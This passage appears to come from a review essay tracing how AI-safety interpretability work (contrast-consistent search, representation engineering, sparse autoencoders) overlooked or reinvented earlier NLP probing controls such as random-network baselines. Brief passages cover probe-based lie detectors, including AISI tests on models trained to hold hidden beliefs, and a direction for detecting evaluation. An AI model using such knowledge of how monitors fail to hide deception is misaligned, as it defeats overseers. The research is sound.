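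Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had already found that truth directions, including those from supervised methods, can shift with irrelevant surrounding text. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS to measure how consistently a model separates statements of opposite polarity. It cites both amnesic probing and the main critiques of CCS, so at least some people working on the method now read both literatures.

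Researchers have kept using contrast pairs more than the loss function, as Emmons would have predicted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds a direction for whether a model is being evaluated using only 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt framed as a test and one as real use. It doesn't need a consistency loss because the test prompt in each pair is already known. It compares the results with those from a random direction.

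Some papers still cite CCS for more than it established. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with recovering a latent truth direction and showing that models represent facts correctly even when they answer wrongly. Its own method subtracts average activations over fifty labelled examples. The result is a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations, although the paper presents the method as a break with probing because it involves no optimisation.

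Researchers who study lie detection have taken more account of the criticism. Both *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) cite Levinstein and Herrmann. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared four lie detectors, of which two were activation probes and none used CCS. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. AISI also tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and both activation probes did much worse on these. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because AISI had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

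## 2022 to 2024: what the safety papers cited, and the complaints that followed

Most critics of CCS asked whether it worked. Others complained that the CCS paper and later safety papers ignored earlier NLP research on probing. That complaint is easier to check, because readers can look for the NLP work in each paper's reference list.

### Two reference lists

Critics singled out the two papers compared here, the CCS paper and *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). In the second, 21 researchers, led from the Center for AI Safety, looked for directions in activation space that correspond to honesty, harmfulness and other traits, then used those directions to change what a model does.

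| | Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Zou and colleagues, first version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Preprint, then ICLR | Preprint |
| Cites Alain and Bengio on linear probes | No | No |
| Cites Belinkov's review of probing | No | No |
| Cites Hewitt and Liang on control tasks | No | No |
| Cites Elazar and colleagues on amnesic probing | No | No |
| Random or arbitrary-label control | No | Yes, a shuffled vector in a steering experiment |
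| Causal intervention | No | Yes |

Two papers are too few to show how often safety researchers cited this work, and these two probably cite less of it than average, since people had complained about them. The "Alice" and "Bob" paper by Mallen and colleagues cites Alain and Bengio, at least in its current version. Mallen and 20 co-authors had released *Representation Engineering* about two months earlier, and it didn't cite them. The CCS column describes the paper's current version, but researchers add references much more often than they remove them, so the first version is unlikely to have cited more.

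The CCS paper cites plenty of work from ACL and its sister conference EMNLP, most of it on prompting or datasets, but it leaves out the research on probing. Its related-work section has two headings, one on prompting a model without examples and one on truthfulness. One of its four authors, Dan Klein, is a prominent NLP researcher, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule sorts papers by their lead authors, so his name doesn't move the paper into the NLP group.

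The most likely reason for the omission is that Burns and colleagues thought of CCS as a way to get answers out of a model, so the natural comparison was with other ways of getting answers. That doesn't entirely excuse it, because they call their own classifier a probe and use a supervised probe as the ceiling for its accuracy.

### What the CCS authors checked instead

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested other explanations for its results. The main concern was that CCS might only be recovering what the model would have said anyway. To rule this out, the researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words and gave it text with no hidden words, so that its outputs would mean little. They also put the answer in the middle of the prompt and read the activations at the end. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared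 with 71.6% for the best method they found that used the model's outputs.

This is a good control for the question they were asking. It doesn't show how much of the 93.7% depends on the network having learned anything, which is what Hewitt and Liang or Zhang and Bowman would have asked. Running CCS on an untrained copy of DeBERTa would have helped answer that with little extra work.

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on very small numbers of contrast pairs, repeating each run with 32 random samples. It sometimes did well with a single pair, although results varied a lot between datasets, and they took this as a sign that the truth direction was easy to find. They did not mention that Voita and Titov had built a measure on similar reasoning two years earlier, treating a property as easy to extract if a probe needs few examples to learn it. That measure needs labels, so it would not have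 transferred directly to CCS. But Burns and colleagues could have used the warning that comes with it, that needing few examples means little until someone has tried the same thing on a comparison network.

### A complaint from inside AI safety

In February 2023, two months after the CCS paper, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a forum post accusing his own community of reinventing, reframing or renaming other people's work. He had often heard colleagues advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He had also heard them use "traditional interpretability" as a disparaging term for everything outside mechanistic interpretability.

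Casper offered a rough measurement from a survey of interpretability methods that he had helped to write. Of its 21 subsections, only four consisted in significant part of work from the AI safety community, and only one was about circuits. This counts topics, so it depends on how the survey divided them. It suggests that safety researchers were working in a small part of the field, but it can't show whether they had read about the rest.

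CCS was one of several examples in the post, and Casper described his two objections to it as nitpicks. He thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name, since the paper calls the classifier a probe but doesn't engage with the probing literature. He added that other people had already trained probes without ordinary supervision, and gave a 2021 paper by Hoyt and colleagues as an example. He also thought "self-supervised" was more accurate than "unsupervised", because the method needs paired true and false statements.

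The reference list supports the complaint about citations. The complaint about supervision is mostly about terminology, and "unsupervised" is defensible for the training step because it uses no truth labels.

Neither the title nor the abstract of the CCS paper contains the word "probe" or "probing". An NLP researcher searching for new work on probing could easily have missed it, and a safety researcher starting from the abstract would have had no hint that a probing literature existed. Casper asked people to choose names that would make this kind of isolation less likely.

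He accused the paper of failing to give credit, which is one of the three things "you reinvented this" can mean. He didn't claim or show that anyone had published CCS before.

### How forum readers replied

Many readers agreed with him. One said that the same thing happened in research on how AI systems learn human values, and another said that alignment researchers knew nothing about causality more recent than a 2008 textbook.

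The reader who raised human values also suggested that causal scrubbing, a safety group's method for testing hypotheses about what a network computes, might duplicate work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. A member of the causal scrubbing team answered that they had known that work well before they wrote their post and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. A citation missing from a table like the one above therefore doesn't prove that the researchers hadn't read the work.

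The most careful objection came from a commenter who thought Casper was conflating two situations. It is normal for groups in any large field to use different words for similar things, but it becomes a problem when a group is cut off and wastes effort as a result. As evidence that this had happened, the commenter wanted Casper to name a result that someone had presented as new and the earlier paper that contained it. The commenter argued that researchers often work on the same topic but do exactly the same technical thing much less often than people think, and that someone always complains that their favourite paper wasn't cited.

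Casper's best evidence of harm came from a different example, the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Safety researchers had adopted them for a problem that much of machine learning already studied as "entanglement", in which single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Casper said the missing citations mattered less than the new vocabulary, which had started a separate line of research and confused people, himself included. This evidence is his own testimony, however, and he didn't name an experiment that had been repeated.

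Another commenter voted strongly against the post, arguing that reinventing and reframing are valuable. People don't see everything that follows from what they know, and restating an old idea can help them see its consequences sooner. A favourite example from physics is the potential function, which Lagrange introduced to shorten calculations about gravity. It added nothing to the theory, yet it's now hard to imagine mechanics without it. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but replied that it can also be harmful, and that a general defence of it didn't show that these particular cases had done any good.

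Both sides have a point, but for probing it helps to consider the research question separately from the checks on the results. ARC's framing of the problem added something new, the case in which the human labels are wrong. It's much harder to see what anyone gained by not knowing about random-network baselines. A researcher who knows about a control can still decide that it doesn't fit, and that would often have been the right decision about using control tasks with CCS.

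### How representation engineering works

Zou and colleagues presented their paper in October 2023 as the start of a new "top-down" approach. They proposed to start with patterns of activity across a whole layer and leave the smaller mechanisms aside, whereas mechanistic interpretability starts with neurons and the connections between them. Their basic method, a three-step procedure called linear artificial tomography (LAT), takes its name from brain scanning.

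1. Put a set of texts into a template that makes the model consider the concept. For truthfulness, the template would ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a text, and end with "The amount of truthfulness is".
2. Record the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
3. Pair up the recorded vectors, subtract one from the other in each pair, and find the direction v along which these differences vary most.

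The researchers call v the reading vector. To score a new text with activations h, they compute v·h. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough to find v. For behaviours such as lying, they run the same instruction with two prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract one set of activations from the other.

The second case needs a small adjustment. Suppose each difference is roughly d plus noise, where d is the change the behaviour makes. Principal component analysis, the technique used in step 3, subtracts the average and then finds the direction of greatest variation. Here the average is close to d, so subtracting it removes what the researcher wants to find. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. The average is then close to zero, the differences lie at about +d and −d, and the direction of greatest variation is close to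 d as long as the noise is small.

This is very similar to the top principal component method in the CCS paper, which Zou and colleagues do cite. They went further by using v to change the model. The simplest way is to add a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. A second way pushes activations further towards whichever side they are already on. They used this second method to make a model more sensitive to harmful requests. Without it, the model refused 65% of harmful instructions disguised by hand and only 16% of those disguised by an automatic attack. With it, the model refused 84% and 83%. It still followed 96% and 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%.

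The main reading result was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Three sizes of the chat model Llama 2 averaged 32.3% under the standard multiple-choice evaluation and 47.2% with a better zero-shot method. LAT averaged between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three sets of texts the researchers used to find the vector. For the middle-sized model, one of those sets gave 49.6%, slightly less than the better zero-shot method's 50.3%. The averages show that reading activations can be more accurate than asking the model, as the CCS paper had also found. Neither baseline was an ordinary supervised probe, so the results don't show that LAT reads activations better than a probe does.

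### Old tests with new names

Zou and colleagues took evaluation seriously despite the gaps in their reference list. They state that a reading vector's accuracy is only evidence of correlation, and list four kinds of experiment that support different conclusions. NLP researchers had already done most of these kinds of experiment.

| Name in *Representation Engineering* | What the researcher does | Earlier work in NLP |
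|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Measures how well the direction predicts the concept, including on new kinds of data | Ordinary probing |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the activity and watches the model's behaviour | Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018 |
| Termination | Removes the activity and measures how much worse the model gets | Elazar and colleagues, 2020 |
| Recovery | Removes the concept, puts the activity back and measures the improvement | Partly, in Elazar and colleagues' second control |

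The third match is close, but the last is loose, because Elazar and colleagues gave their model the correct label after the deletion to find out whether they had deleted too much. For termination and recovery, Zou and colleagues cite lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics. They seem to have reached the logic of amnesic probing by analogy with biology. A reader who followed their references would have learned about brain lesions but not about the random-direction comparison that Elazar and colleagues had found they needed.

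They did use a comparison of this kind in one experiment, on memorised text. They found one reading vector by contrasting famous quotations with quotations made up by GPT-4, and another by doing the same with the openings of well-known books. They then asked Llama 2 to complete more than a hundred famous quotations. As a control, they shuffled the numbers within each vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction.

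| Change to the activations | Exact completions, quotation vector | Exact completions, book-opening vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Shuffled vector | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Vector added | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Vector subtracted | 47.6% | 37.9% |

The shuffled vectors did little, so the large drop from subtracting the real ones wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. General knowledge also survived, since accuracy on the years of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. Oddly, adding the memorisation vector also made exact completions slightly rarer, and by more than the shuffled vector did, so part of the effect may be damage that occurs whether the vector is added or subtracted.

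The steering result matters because style alone might explain the reading result. Famous quotations differ from GPT-4's imitations in style as well as in whether the model has memorised them, so a direction that tracked style could separate the two very well. Conneau and colleagues worried about the same kind of leak, where other words in a sentence gave away the number of its subject. One check is to train a probe on an untrained network, which has memorised nothing. If that probe could also tell the real quotations from the imitations, style would be enough to explain the accuracy. The steering experiment is arguably a better test, because steering along a direction for style alone shouldn't halve the rate of verbatim recall.

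### What the first version left out

The related-work section of the first version divides interpretability into saliency maps, feature visualisation (finding or generating inputs that strongly activate a neuron) and mechanistic interpretability, with no heading for probing. The introduction describes the neuroscientific view that thinking consists of patterns across populations of neurons, and says that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". This was the paper's weakest claim, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, and NLP researchers had been arguing about what such sums show for at least five years.

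The paper credits a series of forum posts by Alex Turner and colleagues, and the resulting preprint, for the method of changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors. It doesn't mention a closely related paper on steering vectors for language models that Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters had published through ACL in 2022, although academics would usually expect a conference paper to be credited ahead of forum posts.

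Zou and colleagues did cite some NLP research. Their reference list includes several 2023 papers on concept erasure, one of them by Shauli Ravfogel, who had helped develop amnesic probing, and an analysis of BERT's attention from the 2019 BlackboxNLP workshop. It also includes two papers on editing facts in language models that Belinkov co-wrote, and another on editing that Jacob Andreas co-wrote. Zou and colleagues had found recent NLP work on changing models but had missed or left out the older work on interpreting them and on how those interpretations can be wrong.

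### The complaints of 2023

Belinkov welcomed the paper on Twitter as important work on making language models fairer and safer, but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" published on the subject over the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who reprint the post, say the work he meant included both direct precedents and improved baselines.

He was right about probing, judging by the first version's reference list. Later versions cite Belinkov and Elazar and colleagues. It isn't clear whether his complaint led to these additions, because Saphra and Wiegreffe date his post only to 2023 and the additions may have come first.

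Andreas's remark from the same year is better known and less specific. He wrote that he was excited to see that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". As reprinted, the post doesn't mention a paper, so it isn't evidence against any particular one. The wording suggests that this happened regularly, but it is unclear from the "we" whether he was blaming outsiders or the whole field.

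Saphra and Wiegreffe quote other complaints from the period, but most weren't about probing:

- Yoav Artzi thought that an ability someone had reported in language models was probably not new, and recalled an example from a 2014 paper on word vectors. He granted that current models probably did it much better.
- Ravfogel said that many claims in a post about autoencoders had appeared before, that the post didn't acknowledge much of the earlier work, and that this was "not atypical". He suspected that many of the findings didn't need the autoencoder at all.
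- Michael Saxon complained that many people who study language models don't engage with ACL's literature. He put part of the blame on policies that made it harder for young researchers to post and publicise preprints, and so drove them to other conferences.

Saxon's complaint is the most interesting of these because it applies to both fields. If NLP conferences discouraged people from submitting, their reviewers lost the chance to tell those people what they had missed.

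These posts show what annoyed several established researchers. They can't show how common the problem was, because Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them, with the writers' permission, to illustrate an argument, and nobody collects posts from researchers who were satisfied with a safety paper's references.

### Was it better than a linear probe?

In early 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered whether representation engineering was clearly better than older probing methods. His post, *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, replied to a popular blogger who had written enthusiastically about the paper. Alexander had compared the method with searching for individual neurons that reveal what a model is thinking. Greenblatt thought this made the method look too good, since searching for neurons probably works badly. He thought the natural comparison was a linear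 probe, which he called an extremely well-known technique.

As far as Greenblatt could tell, the paper made this comparison in one experiment, where an ordinary linear classifier did just as well at reading the model's activations. He was unsure exactly what the researchers had compared, and didn't think one experiment could show much. He expected the two methods to detect lies about equally well, though a linear classifier might need more training data.

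He was also unimpressed that LAT works without labels. LAT finds whatever varies most in the data, so the researcher has to build a dataset in which the concept of interest varies most. He thought this was much like labelling in practice. If something else varies more, LAT finds that instead. People working on CCS had already run into this problem when their method picked out "Banana" and "Shed".

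Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that the reading vector can also change the model's behaviour. Greenblatt accepted that this was a real difference, because a direction from an ordinary classifier seemed to work poorly for steering, which may have a simple geometric explanation.

Take activations with only two coordinates. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. Around each average, both coordinates vary with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If Σ is the matrix of these variances and covariances, the best linear classifier points along

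Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false) ∝ (1, −0.8).

The classifier uses the second coordinate, even though true and false statements don't differ there, because it helps cancel noise in the first. With normally distributed noise, the classifier labels about 95% of statements correctly, compared with about 84% for the difference between the averages, (1, 0). But adding (1, −0.8) to an activation to make a statement look true also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth, and this may disturb something else. Adding (1, 0) leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

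So the best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the difference between averages as a probe for truth, under the name mass-mean probing:

θ = μ_true − μ_false, with p(true) = σ(θ·h).

The difference between averages requires no training loop, and anyone with labelled statements can compute it in one pass. LAT's reading vector approximates a similar difference when the concept accounts for most of the variation between pairs. Greenblatt assumed that taking the difference between averages was already a well-known way to build a classifier. He connected it with the vectors that Turner and colleagues had added to activations, and with the erasure method LEACE.

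If the goal was steering, though, he thought the researchers should have compared their method with fine-tuning the model on examples of good behaviour, and he didn't believe they had. He allowed that their method might need fewer examples. He also wasn't convinced that a direction which steers well must be measuring the right thing. Adding a "lying" vector might make a model lie more because the vector represents that the text so far contains lies, which makes further lies more likely, just as a prompt full of false answers would. The vector might then not activate when a model is about to tell its first lie, which is the case a lie detector most needs to catch.

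Greenblatt still thought the paper was useful because it gave a clear framework for using simple classifiers to catch dangerous behaviour, and because it combined reading and steering so that each could help check the other. He didn't know whether anyone had already used a difference between averages for both, but Giulianelli and colleagues had done both with an ordinary probe in 2018, for grammatical number.

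## 2024 to 2026: old control questions return for newer methods

Greenblatt had wanted someone to compare representation engineering with an ordinary linear probe. Over the next two years, researchers made that comparison for this method and for newer ones. They also returned to two questions that NLP researchers had debated by 2020: whether a probe can predict meaningless labels, and whether a method finds similar things in an untrained network.

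### Can a probe read any combination of features?

In comments on Farquhar and colleagues' paper about CCS, Samuel Marks doubted that some of its results were possible. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that when a language model has a direction for each of two features, it may well have one for their XOR too. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong. They showed that Shah was right, and in January 2024 Marks published them as *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*

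The XOR ("exclusive or") of two yes-or-no features is 1 when exactly one is present. Marks took statements about where cities are located, put "Alice" in front of half and "Bob" in front of the rest, and recorded which contained "not".

| Statement | Starts with "Alice" | Contains "not" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
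| The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can't compute the last column from the two before it. With those two features as a and b, the probe answers 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. The middle rows require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The first and last rows require c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. A linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, for example by answering 1 whenever either feature is present. If one scores well above 75%, the XOR must be available along another direction in the network.

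Marks trained linear probes on activations from the middle of LLaMA-2-13B, taken at the full stop, and tested them on held-out statements. In every case he tried, he found probes that classified the XOR of two features perfectly or almost perfectly. One example was whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in a sentence, which has no obvious use for the model.

The result is worrying because it suggests that probes should fail whenever the data changes. Suppose someone trains a probe for truth on data in which an unrelated feature b is always absent. Truth is a = ±1, and x = ±1 is the model's representation of "a XOR b". In the training data x always equals a, so training can't distinguish the two, and the probe may learn the score a + x = 2a. If b is present in all the test data, x equals −a, so the score is a − a = 0 and the probe does no better than chance. However, a probe that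 Marks trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements.

Shah suggested that the model represents basic features more strongly than their combinations. Suppose truth varies between +2 and −2, the XOR varies between +1 and −1, and the probe gives them weights of 2 and 1. A true statement then scores 4 + 1 = 5 in training and 4 − 1 = 3 in the test, so the probe is less confident but still right. This explanation fits Marks's data, in which "Alice" and "not" lay along the first three principal components and their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. Neither Marks nor Shah was sure why the model would represent basic features more strongly.

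Marks also repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but no longer beat 75% on their XOR. This is a version of the random-network baseline that NLP researchers had used since 2018, although Marks didn't name any of their papers. The result counts against the idea that any large network produces XORs by accident. Fabien Roger, who had tested CCS with random probes, got a more mixed result when he passed artificial data through ten random layers. XORs became readable there if the input repeated each feature many times.

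Other replies suggest that "arbitrary" is too strong. One commenter tested a different model on product reviews and could read each feature with over 90% accuracy, but never got above 75% on their XOR. In another test, on the small model Pythia-70m, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at one point in training.

A reader also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%, which shouldn't happen on a fair test. The cause was how Marks had split a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If eight of them end up in the training set, including all five true ones, the probe learns that "India" suggests truth, but the two left for the test are both false. Marks admitted the mistake, said people make it all the time, and reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs.

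Hewitt and Liang had taken success on arbitrary labels as a sign that a probe was too powerful. Marks's probes, however, were already linear, and they succeeded on the trained network but failed on the shuffled one, so the model had done at least part of the computation. *Probing via Prompting* had raised this possibility in 2022. Ravichander and colleagues' probes had found a useless letter that was present in the input, whereas the XOR was not written in Marks's sentences.

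This may also explain why CCS worked on models that seemed too small to understand its prompts. Suppose a prompt contains a film review followed by the answer "positive" or "negative". If the review contains "great" and the answer is "positive", or if neither is true, the answer is probably right. If a model represents the XOR of these two conditions, a probe can therefore guess fairly well whether the answer is right, even if the model hasn't understood the question. Subtracting group averages, as CCS does, wouldn't remove the XOR. When Marks subtracted the averages of the negated and plain statements separately, linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect XORs that involved it.

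### Sparse autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

By 2024 many safety researchers had moved on from probes to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which look for features without anyone naming them first. Robert Huben, the early critic of CCS, co-wrote one of the two 2023 papers that made them popular. An SAE takes an activation vector x and rewrites it in terms of a much larger set of features:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

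Each number in z measures how active one feature is, σ sets weak activity to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature, so only a few features are active at once. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without labels. If that's right, most of the old questions about probes apply to SAEs too.

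Researchers usually use a second language model to label the features. It reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". To score the description, a model is given passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge which marks correctly show where the feature is active. Many people took a high score as evidence that the SAE had found something the network uses.

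Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on networks whose weights were wholly or mostly random. They used Pythia models of several sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had its weights from before training, another had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third kept its trained word vectors but had random weights everywhere else. As a control, they used the trained network but replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared.

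On the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers, who could use these scores to distinguish a trained one-layer network from a random one. The first people to use SAEs on language models had therefore tried a random network, but only a tiny one.

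Heap and colleagues then measured how many different words activate each feature. They computed the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word i. The entropy is zero when a feature responds to a single word. It rose from layer to layer in the trained network but stayed low in the randomised ones. A feature that responds only to the word "river" gets a high score because it is easy to describe, but even an untrained network can produce one. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks had also been good at keeping track of individual words.

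Structure in the input can survive random weights. If the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features with only a few active, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W(noise). This has the same form, so an SAE could still find z. Real networks do more than multiply matrices, and Heap and colleagues left open how much of their result this explains.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title places the problem in the scores rather than the autoencoders, which fits the evidence better because the entropy result shows that SAEs do find different things in trained networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on saliency maps for images as a precedent for the random-weight test. They also cite a 2024 paper on random transformers co-written by Jacob Andreas, who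 had joked about people reinventing probing. They don't cite Conneau, or Zhang and Bowman, or Wieting and Kiela. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined whether SAEs beat random baselines and cited Heap's paper, among others.

### A hundred random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a worse one, which is that a random network can give a large, real effect that has nothing to do with training. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon result but doesn't help with this second problem.

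They propose to turn the random-network baseline into a significance test. Run the same probe on B randomised copies of the network, count how many score at least as well as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

A test with only 20 copies can pass the usual 5% threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Méloux and colleagues used 100 copies in three experiments.

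The first experiment probed BERT for whether a film review was positive. Every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. At the 5% threshold, at least five of the hundred random networks did as well as the trained one. A random network can do well on this task because the probe read an average over all the words, a review's tone depends heavily on words like "awful", and a random network still gives "awful" a recognisable vector. There may still be a difference between the trained and random networks, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the gap was growing in the later layers.

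In the second, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The third reran a well-known test for geographic information in a model. A linear probe predicted latitude and longitude from place names and was scored by R², the share of the variation it accounts for. Pythia-160m's word vectors alone gave about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layer the difference between trained and random was far too large to be luck. So the model had learned some geography beyond its word vectors, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The random copies in this test kept their trained word vectors, as Wieting and Kiela's had, which makes them the stricter kind of baseline.

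Méloux and colleagues credit the earlier NLP work, citing Conneau, Ravichander, Belinkov, Pimentel, Voita and Titov, and Elazar, and say that early probing papers foreshadowed their test. Their main addition is repetition, which gives a range of scores for random networks instead of just one. They also suggest comparisons that need less compute for large models. One of these, randomly rotating a layer's activations, would make no difference to an ordinary linear probe on that layer, because the probe can rotate its weights to match. It would be a sensible test for claims about single neurons.

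### Does a plain probe do as well?

If SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, a probe built on SAEs should need less data or be less affected by bad data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. The senior author was Neel Nanda, so the test came from within mechanistic interpretability, where SAEs were the favoured tool.

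For each task, they found the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, kept 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared the results with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including ordinary logistic regression. With so many options, an SAE could win on the test set by chance. To avoid this, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, with and without SAEs among the options, and checked whether including SAEs improved the test results.

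With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 tasks, and test performance went down slightly. SAEs didn't help when training data was scarce or when one class was rare. They also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and usually when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations (guessing scores 0.5), because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

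Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how someone could get that result. When their SAE probes and baselines both used only the last word of each text, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every word, then fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way to do so. Conneau had made the same point about simple baselines in 2018, using averaged word vectors.

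SAEs did seem good at finding problems in datasets. On a task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature scored 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when run over a large collection of other text, so the researchers could have found the flaw without an SAE. An SAE feature did have a clear advantage in spotting ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as correct.

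Kantamneni and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's work on linear probes, and they cite amnesic probing as an example of removing knowledge from models. They don't cite Belinkov's review or Conneau. Their experiments are still among the most careful in this literature, so a missing citation is weak evidence that researchers haven't thought about baselines.

### AxBench and the reply to it

At about the same time, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a Stanford group that included several established NLP researchers, built *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing these methods. It tested detection (telling whether a text involves a given concept) and steering (making the model write about that concept). The concepts came from the descriptions of existing SAE features, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the examples, and each supervised method got 144 examples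 per concept.

AxBench includes the comparison that Greenblatt had asked for, testing Zou and colleagues' linear artificial tomography against an ordinary linear probe and the difference between average activations. It also tests a classifier that only counts words and doesn't use the model's activations. The difference between averages was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting the model worked best, followed by fine-tuning it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

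GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while the model under study wrote the ones that didn't, so a classifier could have learned to distinguish the two models' writing instead of detecting the concept. The test set partly guards against this by including texts by GPT-4o-mini that use a related word in the wrong sense. A classifier that had only learned GPT-4o-mini's style would wrongly flag those too.

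Wu and colleagues cite Conneau's probing tasks and list Giulianelli's 2018 paper among the origins of work that intervenes on a model. This is unsurprising, since their co-author Christopher Manning had co-written a well-known probing paper with John Hewitt.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied with what they call a partial rebuttal. They suspected that AxBench had tested the labels as much as the SAEs. If a feature's automatic label is wrong, turning the feature up will produce text on the wrong topic, even if the feature steers well towards the topic it actually represents. So they relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They then kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate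 steering strength for each feature.

AxBench's steering score combines three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, the instruction and fluency:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. On this measure, features from several of the sites came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting was still better. Most of the improvement remained when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering for features known to affect the output, so features labelled purely by correlation often had the expected effect on the model's output.

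This is good evidence that bad labels had lowered SAEs' scores, but the comparison with LoRA isn't fair. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores came from new concepts that may be easier. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen think the simpler labels may be the reason. LoRA might well have improved by as much if they had rerun it. They also kept only the best-matched features, so their results show that some SAE features steer well, but someone who wants to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind. They tested only steering, so AxBench's finding on detection still stands. They cite Alain and Bengio, but none of the NLP papers on control tasks or random networks.

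### Which controls a lie detector needs

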